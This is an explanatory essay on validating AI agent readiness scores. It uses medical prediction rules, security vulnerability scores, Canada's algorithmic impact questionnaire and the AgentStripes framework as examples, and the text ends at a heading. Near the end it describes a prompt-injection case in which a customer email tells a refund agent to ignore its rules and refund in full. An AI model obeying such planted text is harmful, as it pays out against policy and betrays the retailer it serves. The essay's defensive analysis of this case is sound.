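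A rule derived from data can still be useless if it fits chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting. Suppose 13 agents each get random ratings from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria, and some are labeled failures at random. If weights can be negative, some set of weights and a pass mark will almost always separate the failures perfectly. Those weights would do no better than guessing on a fourteenth agent.

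Internal validation estimates how much of a rule's apparent accuracy comes from overfitting. In cross-validation, researchers split their sample into, say, five parts, derive the rule from four, test it on the fifth, and rotate until they have tested on every part. They have to repeat the whole derivation each time, including the choice of criteria, because otherwise the test cases will have influenced the rule.

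All those cases still come from one place. In external validation, researchers, ideally ones who didn't build the rule, apply it unchanged to new cases from a different setting. Performance usually drops. The rule may still be somewhat overfitted to the original cases, staff elsewhere may record the predictors differently, and the new cases may be more difficult. The new cases may also be more alike, which makes them harder for any rule to tell apart.

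An impact study then compares what happens when people use the rule with what happens when they don't. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, the original TRIPOD guideline for prediction studies, treats this as a separate kind of research. An accurate rule can fail an impact study because doctors ignore it or because it adds nothing to what they already know.

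### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score separates failing cases from sound ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failing case has a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one. For a small sample, the AUC can be calculated by hand. Suppose two agents failed, with scores of 62 and 77, and four did not, with scores of 70, 77, 81 and 90. Each cell below is 1 if the failed agent had the lower score, 0 if it had the higher score and ½ if they tied.

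| | Sound, 70 | Sound, 77 | Sound, 81 | Sound, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed, 77 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

The cells add up to 6.5 out of 8, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual failure rates, is poor. Suppose the retailer predicts a 10% risk of serious failure for ten agents and a 2% risk for another 90. All ten agents in the first group fail, and none of the others do. The AUC is 1, but the expected number of failures was only 10 × 0.10 + 90 × 0.02 = 2.8, compared with the ten that occurred. A manager who accepts any predicted risk below 15% would have released all ten agents that failed.

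Real rules have milder forms of this fault. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a Dutch model for recognizing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in adults in primary care. Its developers also tested it on 440 patients at a teaching hospital. Two versions had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.84, but the number of patients who had sepsis was 1.4 times what one version predicted and 1.5 times what the other predicted.

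To check the calibration of a total such as 77, someone must first attach a probability of failure to it, for instance by recording that 6% of agents with totals between 75 and 80 failed within 90 days.

### A rule that worked: injured ankles

*Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) reports that hospitals used to X-ray almost everyone with an injured ankle, although only about 15% have a significant fracture. Under the Ottawa rules, doctors order an ankle X-ray only if the patient has tenderness at particular points on the bones at either side of the ankle, or can't put weight on the foot. The rules are an unweighted checklist in which any one of these signs is enough to order an X-ray, much as any one hard block is enough to stop an agent's deployment.

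In *A study to develop clinical decision rules* (1991), Stiell derived the first version of the ankle X-ray rules from patients at two university hospitals. The 689 sets of ankle X-rays showed 70 significant fractures, and the criteria caught them all. This was weak evidence, since Stiell had chosen the criteria to fit those cases. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) reports that researchers then tested and refined the rules on 1,032 patients and tested the refined version on another 453.

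The impact study, *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), came a year later. It compared 2,342 adults seen at two hospitals during five months before and five months after doctors at one hospital adopted the rules. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at that hospital and rose by 2% at the other. Among patients without a fracture, those who went home without an X-ray spent 80 minutes in the department, compared with 116 minutes for those who were X-rayed. The rules identified all 74 ankle fractures.

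That trial was not randomised, and it compared a university hospital with a community hospital. But a randomised trial in Paris had a similar result: X-ray requests fell by 22% in the hospitals that introduced the rules and hardly changed in the others. The effect weakened somewhat afterwards, with the share of patients sent for X-rays rising from 79% to 83%. Even a good rule helps only if people keep using it. In a trial described in *Effectiveness of implementation strategies*, clinicians used the ankle rules for 93% of patients with computer reminders and 62% without.

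The rules have also done well in other countries. Yazdani and colleagues found that the rules caught all 37 fractures among 200 patients in Iran. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures* (2003) combined 27 studies of 15,581 patients and put sensitivity, the share of fractures that the rules catch, at almost 100%.

In a more recent and less favourable review, *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (2022), Gomes, Chau and colleagues pooled 15 studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 91%, with individual results from 59% to 100%. They attribute the drop mainly to three studies. One used altered criteria and counted fractures in other bones, one covered only soldiers, and one relied on X-ray referral forms that may have left out symptoms. Without those three, the published counts give a sensitivity of 98.6%. Small changes in who applies a rule, and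 to whom, can evidently make it much less accurate.

The rules are much worse at identifying patients without a fracture. In the same review, they called for an X-ray in three quarters of those patients. They are still useful because the alternative was to X-ray nearly everyone, and because missing a fracture is worse than taking an unnecessary X-ray.

### A rule that disappointed: the Epic sepsis model

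Epic Systems sells electronic records software to hospitals. Its first sepsis model calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although nobody outside the company had adequately tested it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model caught just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with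 sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how the outcome was defined. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and excluded scores from after treatment had begun.

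Other hospitals had mixed results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

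In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed some of the criticisms and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. Some of the Michigan researchers then tested it at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 hospital visits, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

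The improvement is large, but hospitals still need to set their own alert threshold before using the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts save lives. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

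### How many failures a test needs

How much a validation study can establish depends mostly on the number of failures in it. In the 1994 ankle trial, for example, the rules caught all 74 ankle fractures and all 19 fractures in the middle of the foot, a sensitivity of 100% for both. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, was 95% to 100% for the ankle and 82% to 100% for the foot.

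The same applies to an AUC. When the true AUC is about 0.8, a standard approximation for its uncertainty is

standard error² ≈ 0.071 / F + 0.027 / S,

where F is the number of failed agents and S the number of sound ones. Sound agents are usually plentiful, so the first term dominates.

| Agents followed | Failures | AUC | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.80 | ± 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.80 | ± 0.23 |
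| 1,000 | 50 | 0.80 | ± 0.07 |

If only five agents fail, tracking ten times as many agents adds almost no evidence about whether a score predicts failure. Having more reviewers rate the same agents doesn't help much either, because it makes the scores steadier without adding failures. If no agents fail, nobody can calculate an AUC, however many agents pass.

An old rule of thumb for deriving a scoring rule is to have at least ten failures per candidate criterion, and a common minimum for external validation is 100 failures and 100 non-failures. Newer guidance replaces these fixed numbers with calculations based on how precise the results need to be, but the old figures show the rough scale. If 5% of agents fail seriously, deriving weights for 12 criteria would take 120 failures and so about 2,400 agents, and a separate validation would take another 2,000. Thousands of refunds by a single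 agent can show precisely how often that agent goes wrong, but they can't show whether scores predict failure, because that requires comparing agents with different scores.

Medical researchers also have standards for reporting and judging this work. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the original guideline to cover machine learning and lists 27 items to report. A study can report every item and still be badly designed, so reviewers use a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, to judge the risk of bias. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

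*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* lists what reviewers check in a study's analysis, including sample size, missing data, overfitting and leakage, where information about the outcome gets into the predictors. Many studies do poorly. In *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, a review of AI for brain injuries, all ten prediction studies assessed with PROBAST+AI had a high risk of bias. Developers of agent scores would therefore do better to follow medicine's standards than to copy its typical studies.

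### Severity and probability in computer security

Computer security uses both a checklist formula and a score trained on outcomes, so the two can be compared directly. The checklist formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), describes how severe a software flaw is, and its raters often disagree. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train it on records of real attacks and publish new scores every day.

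Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that develops the model, compares EPSS and CVSS as guides to which flaws to fix. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more means fixing 50.7% of all published flaws. This covers 74.6% of the flaws that attackers exploit in the following month, but only about 6% of the flaws fixed are among those exploited. With EPSS, a company could cover about as many exploited flaws by fixing 6% of all published flaws, and 47% of those it fixed would be exploited. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the current version, released on 15 June 2026, ranks flaws better still. It scores 0.633 on a measure where version 4 scored 0.514 and guessing scores about 0.025.

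An independent test gave EPSS a smaller lead. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores of flaws 30 days after each was published, leaving out those already in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Of 38,368 flaws from March to December 2025, 40 entered the catalogue in the 180 days after scoring. The top 5% by EPSS contained 16 of them, and the top 5% by CVSS contained five. So many flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 that publication dates decided most of the places in the CVSS top 5%. Even the most favourable way of breaking the ties would have caught only nine.

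For the first quarter of 2026, the order was reversed, with CVSS catching four of 11 exploited flaws and EPSS three. Breaking ties differently could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five. The sample had 15,141 flaws, but 11 exploited ones are too few to tell which score is better. Both tests used version 4 of EPSS and were harder than the developer's comparison, which included old flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

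Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They found that fewer than 20% of known exploited flaws ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before they entered the catalogue, and concluded that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation. This is a good argument against waiting for 50% before fixing a flaw, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. Only about one flaw in a thousand enters the catalogue, so a flaw with a 5% chance of exploitation is already unusually dangerous, even though most such flaws should go unexploited. To test calibration, one would have to count how many of all the flaws given about 5% were exploited.

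Most readiness checklists resemble CVSS in that experts chose the items and the formula. An equivalent of EPSS would need data that nobody has for agents. For software, Empirical Security records attacks on about 12,000 different flaws a month, and it can still observe attacks on a flaw after many companies have fixed it.

### What this would mean for agents

To validate its score, the retailer would first need to define failure. For example, an agent might count as failed if, within 90 days of release, it pays more than $5,000 in refunds that policy forbids or reveals one customer's data to another. The definition also has to account for workload, because an agent that handles 50,000 requests has more chances to fail than one that handles 500. If the retailer changes the model or the agent's permissions on day 40, the observation period for that score should end that day.

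Someone other than the agent's developers should record the outcomes without knowing the scores, because a high score may persuade people that a wrong refund was a fluke. The retailer would also have to avoid Epic's mistake of counting only the failures that staff noticed and logged, which would show what staff notice rather than how often the agent fails.

This matters especially for agents because their failures can go unrecorded. A customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. A clerk may correct an error without reporting it, and a company may keep a serious incident quiet to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit. Medicine and security have the same problem. Wong and colleagues could not count sepsis that doctors never treated, and Martinuz and Ceravolo warn that a flaw's absence from the catalogue doesn't prove that nobody exploited it.

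Under-reporting can make higher readiness scores appear to predict more failures. Good monitoring raises an agent's score and also reveals more of its failures, so badly monitored agents would appear to fail less often. The remedy is to check every agent equally thoroughly, for example by having auditors examine 500 randomly chosen refunds from each.

Blocked agents are a bigger problem, because the retailer never sees whether they would have failed. Suppose it reviews 100 agents, releases 70 and blocks 30, and seven of the released agents fail. Its records would look the same whether 15 or only three of the blocked agents would have failed. If 15 would have, the gate stopped 15 of 22 failures. If three would have, the blocked agents were no more likely to fail than the released ones, and the gate held back 27 agents that would not have failed.

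The ankle researchers also couldn't see fractures in patients who had no X-ray, so in the 1994 trial they telephoned patients after ten days or asked them to come back. The retailer can follow up on its blocked agents by picking ten of the 30 at random and running them with a clerk approving every refund. It would expect about five to fail if the gate works and about one if it doesn't. The test could miss some failures, because an agent that only proposes refunds can't make every mistake that an independent one can. It would also be reckless for an agent that might leak customer data, so the retailer will have to accept that it doesn't know how many of its blocks on such agents were false.

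The retailer also has to score the version it releases. Suppose reviewers give an agent 40 for security, the developers fix the fault the reviewers found, and the agent then runs without trouble. A study that paired the old score with the fixed agent would count the reviewers' useful warning as a wrong prediction.

The retailer could run an impact study by randomly assigning some of its product teams to the scored gate while the others keep their usual review. It would then compare the two groups' losses from bad agents, delays to good ones and hours spent on reviews. Only a comparison like this would show whether the score improves decisions.

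### Whether medicine is a fair comparison

The ankle rules are a more favourable case than any agent score is likely to be. Ankles still break in the same ways as they did in 1991, and an X-ray shows within the hour whether one is broken. But a company may replace an agent's model before the first 90 days are up, so by the time anyone has collected 100 failures, the agents that produced them may be obsolete.

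The Epic model is a closer match. Sepsis was the same disease in every hospital, yet the model's accuracy depended on the mix of patients, billing practices and when doctors acted. EPSS is closer still, because attackers' behaviour changes constantly. Its developers respond by collecting new outcomes every day and releasing new versions. Empirical Security reports that version 3 lost only a little accuracy over two years, so a score can stay fairly accurate through many changes in the things it rates.

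The retailer needs to validate the scoring method across many agents and versions. If low security ratings go with more forbidden refunds whichever model an agent uses, the evidence is still useful when the model changes. If that relationship changes with every model, the retailer can't know what a security score of 40 implies about the next one, and it shouldn't treat the total score as a forecast.

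Testers can run the same case again with an agent, which they can't do with a patient. Before replacing the model, the retailer can give the old and new versions the same 500 past complaints and compare their refunds within hours. The test will miss anything customers haven't yet tried, so it can't replace records of what happens after release.

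## Where to set the pass mark

Even if a score predicts failure well, the retailer still has to decide how much risk to accept. That depends on how much it would lose by deploying an agent that fails or by blocking one that would have worked, so two companies could sensibly set different pass marks for the same agent.

### A rule based on costs

Let p be the probability that an agent will fail seriously. If the retailer releases the agent, its expected loss is p times the loss from a false pass. If it blocks the agent, its expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a false block, because blocking is a mistake only when the agent would have worked. Blocking is therefore at least as good as releasing when

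p ≥ loss from a false block / (loss from a false pass + loss from a false block).

Suppose deploying a bad refund agent would cost the retailer $380,000, and holding back a good one would cost $20,000 in clerks' wages. The first mistake costs 19 times as much as the second, so the retailer should block any agent whose risk of being bad is at least 1 / (19 + 1), or 5%. Medical researchers use the same rule. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so a patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%.

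The threshold changes with the costs, so a company that uses one pass mark for all its agents is treating their failures as equally expensive. If a cap on refunds halves the loss from a bad agent to $190,000, the threshold rises to 9.5%, and the retailer can release an agent with a 7% risk of being bad, which it should otherwise block. For an agent that could leak customer data at a cost of $10 million, the threshold is 0.2%.

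Many gates also allow release with limits, so a single threshold may not be enough. Suppose that having a clerk approve every refund costs $4,000 and reduces the loss from a bad agent to $60,000. At a 5% risk that the agent is bad, releasing it freely and blocking it would each cost the retailer $19,000 on average, while releasing it with the clerk would cost $7,000. With these figures, the retailer minimizes its average loss by releasing agents freely below a risk of 1.25%, using the clerk between 1.25% and 20%, and blocking agents above 20%.

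Anyone who blocks agents at a given risk is already assuming a ratio between these losses, even if nobody knows how large they are, so it is better to discuss that ratio openly. Blocking at a 5% risk makes sense only if the loss from a false pass is about 19 times the loss from a false block. Blocking at 20% makes sense only if it is about four times as large.

### Why 75 points is not a risk

The retailer can't apply this rule to the refund agent's 77 until past outcomes tie that score to a probability. Suppose it had followed 400 agents that it released before it had a gate:

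| Total score | Agents | Serious failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–74 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 75–79 | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 80–84 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 85–89 | 100 | 2 | 2% |

With a threshold of 5%, the pass mark should be 80, and the refund agent fails. With the cap on refunds and a threshold of 9.5%, the mark could be 70. Neither calculation gives a pass mark of 75. Even these records leave some doubt, because six failures among 100 agents are consistent with a true failure rate from about 2% to 13%.

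Most organisations have no such records and must set the mark by judgement. Medical schools do this too, but some base the judgement on real candidates. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* describes a method in which examiners mark each trainee against a checklist and also give an overall rating. The pass mark is the average checklist score of the trainees they rated as borderline. The retailer could ask experienced operators which past agents were only just fit for release, then average those agents' totals.

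That would be better than picking a round number, but *Psychometrics for physicians* warns that inconsistent judges can set the mark too high or too low and so pass or fail the wrong people. The method also doesn't produce a probability, so the retailer still couldn't check the mark against its costs.

### When failures are rare

A gate's value also depends on the base rate, the share of agents that would fail. Suppose a gate blocks 80% of the agents that would fail (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of those that would not (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 agents at two base rates.

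| | 100 would fail | 10 would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bad agents blocked | 80 | 8 |
| Sound agents blocked | 180 | 198 |
| Bad agents passed | 20 | 2 |
| Sound agents passed | 720 | 792 |
| Failure rate among agents passed | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| Failure rate among agents blocked | 31% | 3.9% |

When 100 agents would fail, the gate cuts the failure rate among released agents from 10% to 2.7% but also blocks 180 sound agents. When only ten would fail, the gate is just as accurate but blocks about 25 sound agents for every bad one it stops.

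To judge whether that price is worth paying, the retailer can use decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical tests and prediction models. It combines the two kinds of error into one figure, the net benefit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w,

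where prevalence is the base rate and w is the odds at the threshold probability. For a threshold of 5%, w is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, so each false block counts as a nineteenth of a bad agent stopped. With a base rate of 10%, the gate's net benefit is

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 1/19 = 0.071.

This is equivalent to stopping 71 bad agents out of every 1,000 without blocking any sound ones. The method compares the result with two policies that need no score at all:

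| Policy | Net benefit, 10% would fail | Net benefit, 1% would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use the gate | 0.071 | −0.002 |
| Block every agent | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| Release every agent | 0 | 0 |

At a base rate of 1%, the retailer would do better to release every agent than to use the gate. If a false block costs one unit and a false pass costs 19, the gate saves 8 × 19 = 152 units by stopping eight bad agents but loses 198 units by blocking 198 sound ones. The gate would be worth using only if a false pass cost at least 25 times as much as a false block.

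Only 3.9% of the agents that the gate blocks would have failed, which is less than the 5% risk the retailer will accept, so it should release even those. In general, a gate is worth using only if the risk the retailer will accept lies between the failure rate among the agents it passes and the failure rate among those it blocks. At the 10% base rate, those rates are 2.7% and 31%. The gate is therefore worth using if a false pass is between 2.25 and 36 times as bad as a false block, a range wide enough that the retailer wouldn't need a precise ratio.

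A decision curve shows the same comparison across a range of thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. The curve can help when one model has better discrimination and another has better calibration. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, and the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit takes account of the harm from a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy, which discrimination and calibration do not.

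### Rating error near the mark

An agent close to the pass mark may pass one review and fail the next. The standard error of measurement expresses this variation in points:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability),

where the standard deviation is the spread of scores across agents. If the spread is 10 points and the reliability of the ratings is 0.8, the standard error is about 4.5 points. Suppose an agent's true score, meaning its average over endless re-ratings, is 77. If errors follow a normal distribution, it would fall below 75 on about a third of re-ratings. An agent with a true score of 73 would reach 75 about equally often, while one with a true score of 85 would fall short only about 1% of the time.

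The problem is worse because the retailer sees only the observed score. If its agents average 70, an agent that scores 77 in a single review probably had some luck. The best estimate of its true score is 75.6, and there is a 44% chance that the true score is below 75.

Greater reliability helps less than one might expect. In *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010) simulated 10,000 candidates taking the same medical exam twice. The exam's reliability was 0.9, which many educators regard as the minimum for important exams. Of the 1,565 candidates who passed the first time, 458 failed the second time. Another 471 candidates failed the first time and passed the second.

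The simulation also shows why the standard error suits a gate better than a reliability coefficient. When only the candidates who had passed retook the same exam, its reliability fell from about 0.90 to 0.70. Their scores were closer together, so errors of about the same size made up more of the variation. The standard error rose only from 3.1 to 3.2 points. If few bad agents reach a gate, its reliability may be poor for the same reason. The retailer needs to know how many points a score could be off, which the standard error indicates.

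One remedy is to replace the single mark with a band in which agents get further tests. *Making students' marks fair* recommends using the standard error to set this band for exams, because measurement error affects only candidates near the mark. With a band of one standard error on each side of 75, the retailer would pass agents above 79.5, block those below 70.5 and retest the rest, including the refund agent. If scores average 70 with a spread of 10, it would retest about three agents in ten. Averaging four independent reviews would halve the standard error, but an agent with a true score of 77 would still score below 75 almost a fifth of the time.

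If the mark reflects the costs, many of these errors matter little, because releasing and blocking have the same expected loss at the mark and nearly the same expected loss close to it. The retailer should spend its retesting budget where new evidence could move an agent well away from the mark, for instance on measuring how often planted text triggers a refund.

Some examiners instead add a margin to the pass mark. The medical study that averaged borderline trainees' scores also tried adding one standard error to the total. A margin reduces false passes but increases false blocks, so it makes sense for a mark set by judgement when false passes do more harm than false blocks. A retailer that has set its mark from past failure rates shouldn't add a margin for rating error, because the scores in its records already contain that error.

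### Errors from too few test runs

A test can be too short even when raters agree perfectly on its results. Suppose the refund agent makes no forbidden payments in 300 independent runs. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of this result, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if an event never occurs in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

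If an agent handles 50,000 requests a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 500 monthly failures. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. They should also spread the runs over many different requests that resemble real use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says reviewers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before they trust a count of zero.

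Small failure rates add up as well. An agent that succeeds on 90% of requests completes eight in a row only about 43% of the time, because 0.9⁸ is 0.43. Testers often report this as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates it from c successes in n trials as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With eight successes in ten trials, this gives 2.2% for eight runs. *AgentWorld* interprets the figure as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would manage that 17% of the time. The estimate is very rough when n is barely larger than k. With ten trials it can only be 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%.

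An average success rate also can't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time. If it always fails on one kind of complaint and never on others, the retailer can send those complaints to a clerk. If it fails on a random tenth of everything, no such rule will help. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the difference by running each task five times and calculating

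consistency = (2s − 1)²,

where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails gets 1. A task that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04.

Researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the 165 GAIA benchmark questions and on 26 customer-service tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Consistency was low for all models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models generally handled faulty tools well but reworded requests less well, so testers should vary the wording as well as repeat the runs.

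The newest models broke far fewer rules on the customer-service tasks, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. A retailer should measure its own agent rather than rely on these results, because Rabanser and colleagues used only one software setup per benchmark and developers have since released stronger models. But the study is good evidence that an agent can succeed more often without behaving more consistently.

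How consistent an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. They suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot phase. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting such minimums before testing begins, which prevents a team from choosing ones that its agent has already met. It also recommends more test runs when results vary or mistakes are costly.

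### A questionnaire with binding cut-offs

Canada's federal government uses a weighted questionnaire whose cut-offs determine what departments must do. Departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system, with or without AI, to make or support decisions about people. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards are worth up to 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from its risk score.

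The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels, with cut-offs at 25%, 50% and 75%. On a scale of 169 points, Level II starts at 43, Level III at 85 and Level IV at 127. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets systems at Levels I and II make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, its most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept these requirements, and the government amended the directive in June 2025.

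Because of the deduction for safeguards, one safeguard point can change a system's level, and with it whether a human has to make the final decision. Suppose a system has a risk score of 90. With 61 safeguard points, just under 80% of the maximum, its score stays at 90, which is Level III. With 62 points, its score drops to 76.5, which is Level II. The same one-point difference changes the level for every risk score from 85 to 99.

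Many of the answers are matters of opinion. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists questions that ask departments to rate effects on people's rights, health or finances from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The tool's current instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it means a department can get a lower impact level by knowing less about its system.

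Two published assessments show how much a single answer can matter. Both used an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, which had a maximum of 126 risk points, so Level II started at 32. In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a model that sorts a backlog of unemployment-benefit recalculations scored 30 points, which put it in Level I. The department answered "no" when asked whether the system would perform an assessment that a human would not otherwise complete.

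Canada's immigration department (IRCC) answered "yes" to the same question about a tool that sorts work-permit applications, saying that the tool scans information faster and summarises it for officers. That answer added two points, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). If the benefits department had read the question the same way, its model would have scored 32 and moved up to Level II. It would then have needed a published expert review, a notice to the public and an analysis of how the system affects different groups, none of which Level I required.

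Answering "yes" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny would also have been enough, since that answer was worth three points. The benefits department answered "no" for its unemployment benefits model, although it acknowledged in its assessment that the model could, in the worst case, wrongly leave someone on a lower benefit.

Such errors are less serious with graduated duties than with a pass/fail gate, because a system just below a cut-off still has to meet the requirements of its own level. But the requirements increase sharply from Level II to Level III, and the government could guard against errors there by having a second team answer the questionnaire whenever a score falls within a few points of a cut-off.

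## What tests of AI agent readiness scores have found

Developers have proposed many readiness scores for AI agents but tested few of them, and so far each score has been tested only by the people who built it. The most thorough test checked whether a score gives the same level twice. Two others are offered as evidence that a score predicts how agents will perform, but one relied on 12 laboratory configurations and the other on experts' opinions. No published study appears to have scored agents before release and then counted their failures in use.

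### How AgentStripes assigns a level

Five developers at Algen.AI, an Indian company, published *AgentStripes* in October 2026. It gives each release of an agent a level from 0 to 7 "stripes", based on its safeguards and other engineering. AI models judge 40 capabilities in 12 areas. They check, for example, whether a run has a limit on steps or spending, whether actions with real effects wait for approval, and whether the published code is free of passwords.

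Each capability gets a rating r from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A separate credit, e, reflects the evidence behind that rating.

| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own test runs | 0.85 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests, or fully independent ones | 1.00 |

The score is a weighted average of the two multiplied together,

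S = 100 × Σ w(r/3)e / Σ w,

where the weight w is 3, 2 or 1 depending on how much harm a weakness could do.

Grading the evidence separately improves on an ordinary checklist, which can give the same tick to a safeguard that somebody described and one that somebody tested. But multiplying the rating by the evidence credit partly hides that difference again. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one in the code, which scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47.

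Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, but three gates can hold an agent at a lower level.

| Gate | Requirement | Highest level without it |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | A rating of at least 1 for documented purpose, running instructions, tool descriptions and password protection | 0 |
| Safety | A rating of at least 2 for each of six safety capabilities | 1 |
| Demonstration | Test runs that show the safety behaviours working | 2 |

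An agent's final level is the number of stripes its score qualifies for or the lowest limit set by the gates, whichever is lower. Even after passing the demonstration gate, an agent needs stronger and more independent tests to rise above level 4, and again to rise above level 6.

One of the six safety capabilities, "untrusted input separated", concerns the refund agent's main fault. The developers give the example of a customer's email that tells an agent to ignore its rules and refund an order in full. In the version they tested, an agent could earn a 2 just for passing such text to the model as data, separate from its instructions, even though the model may still follow it. The next version will give at most a 1 for that. To earn a 2, an agent that has read untrusted text will need either approval for any consequential action or a list of permitted actions fixed beforehand.

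### Ratings that agree and levels that don't

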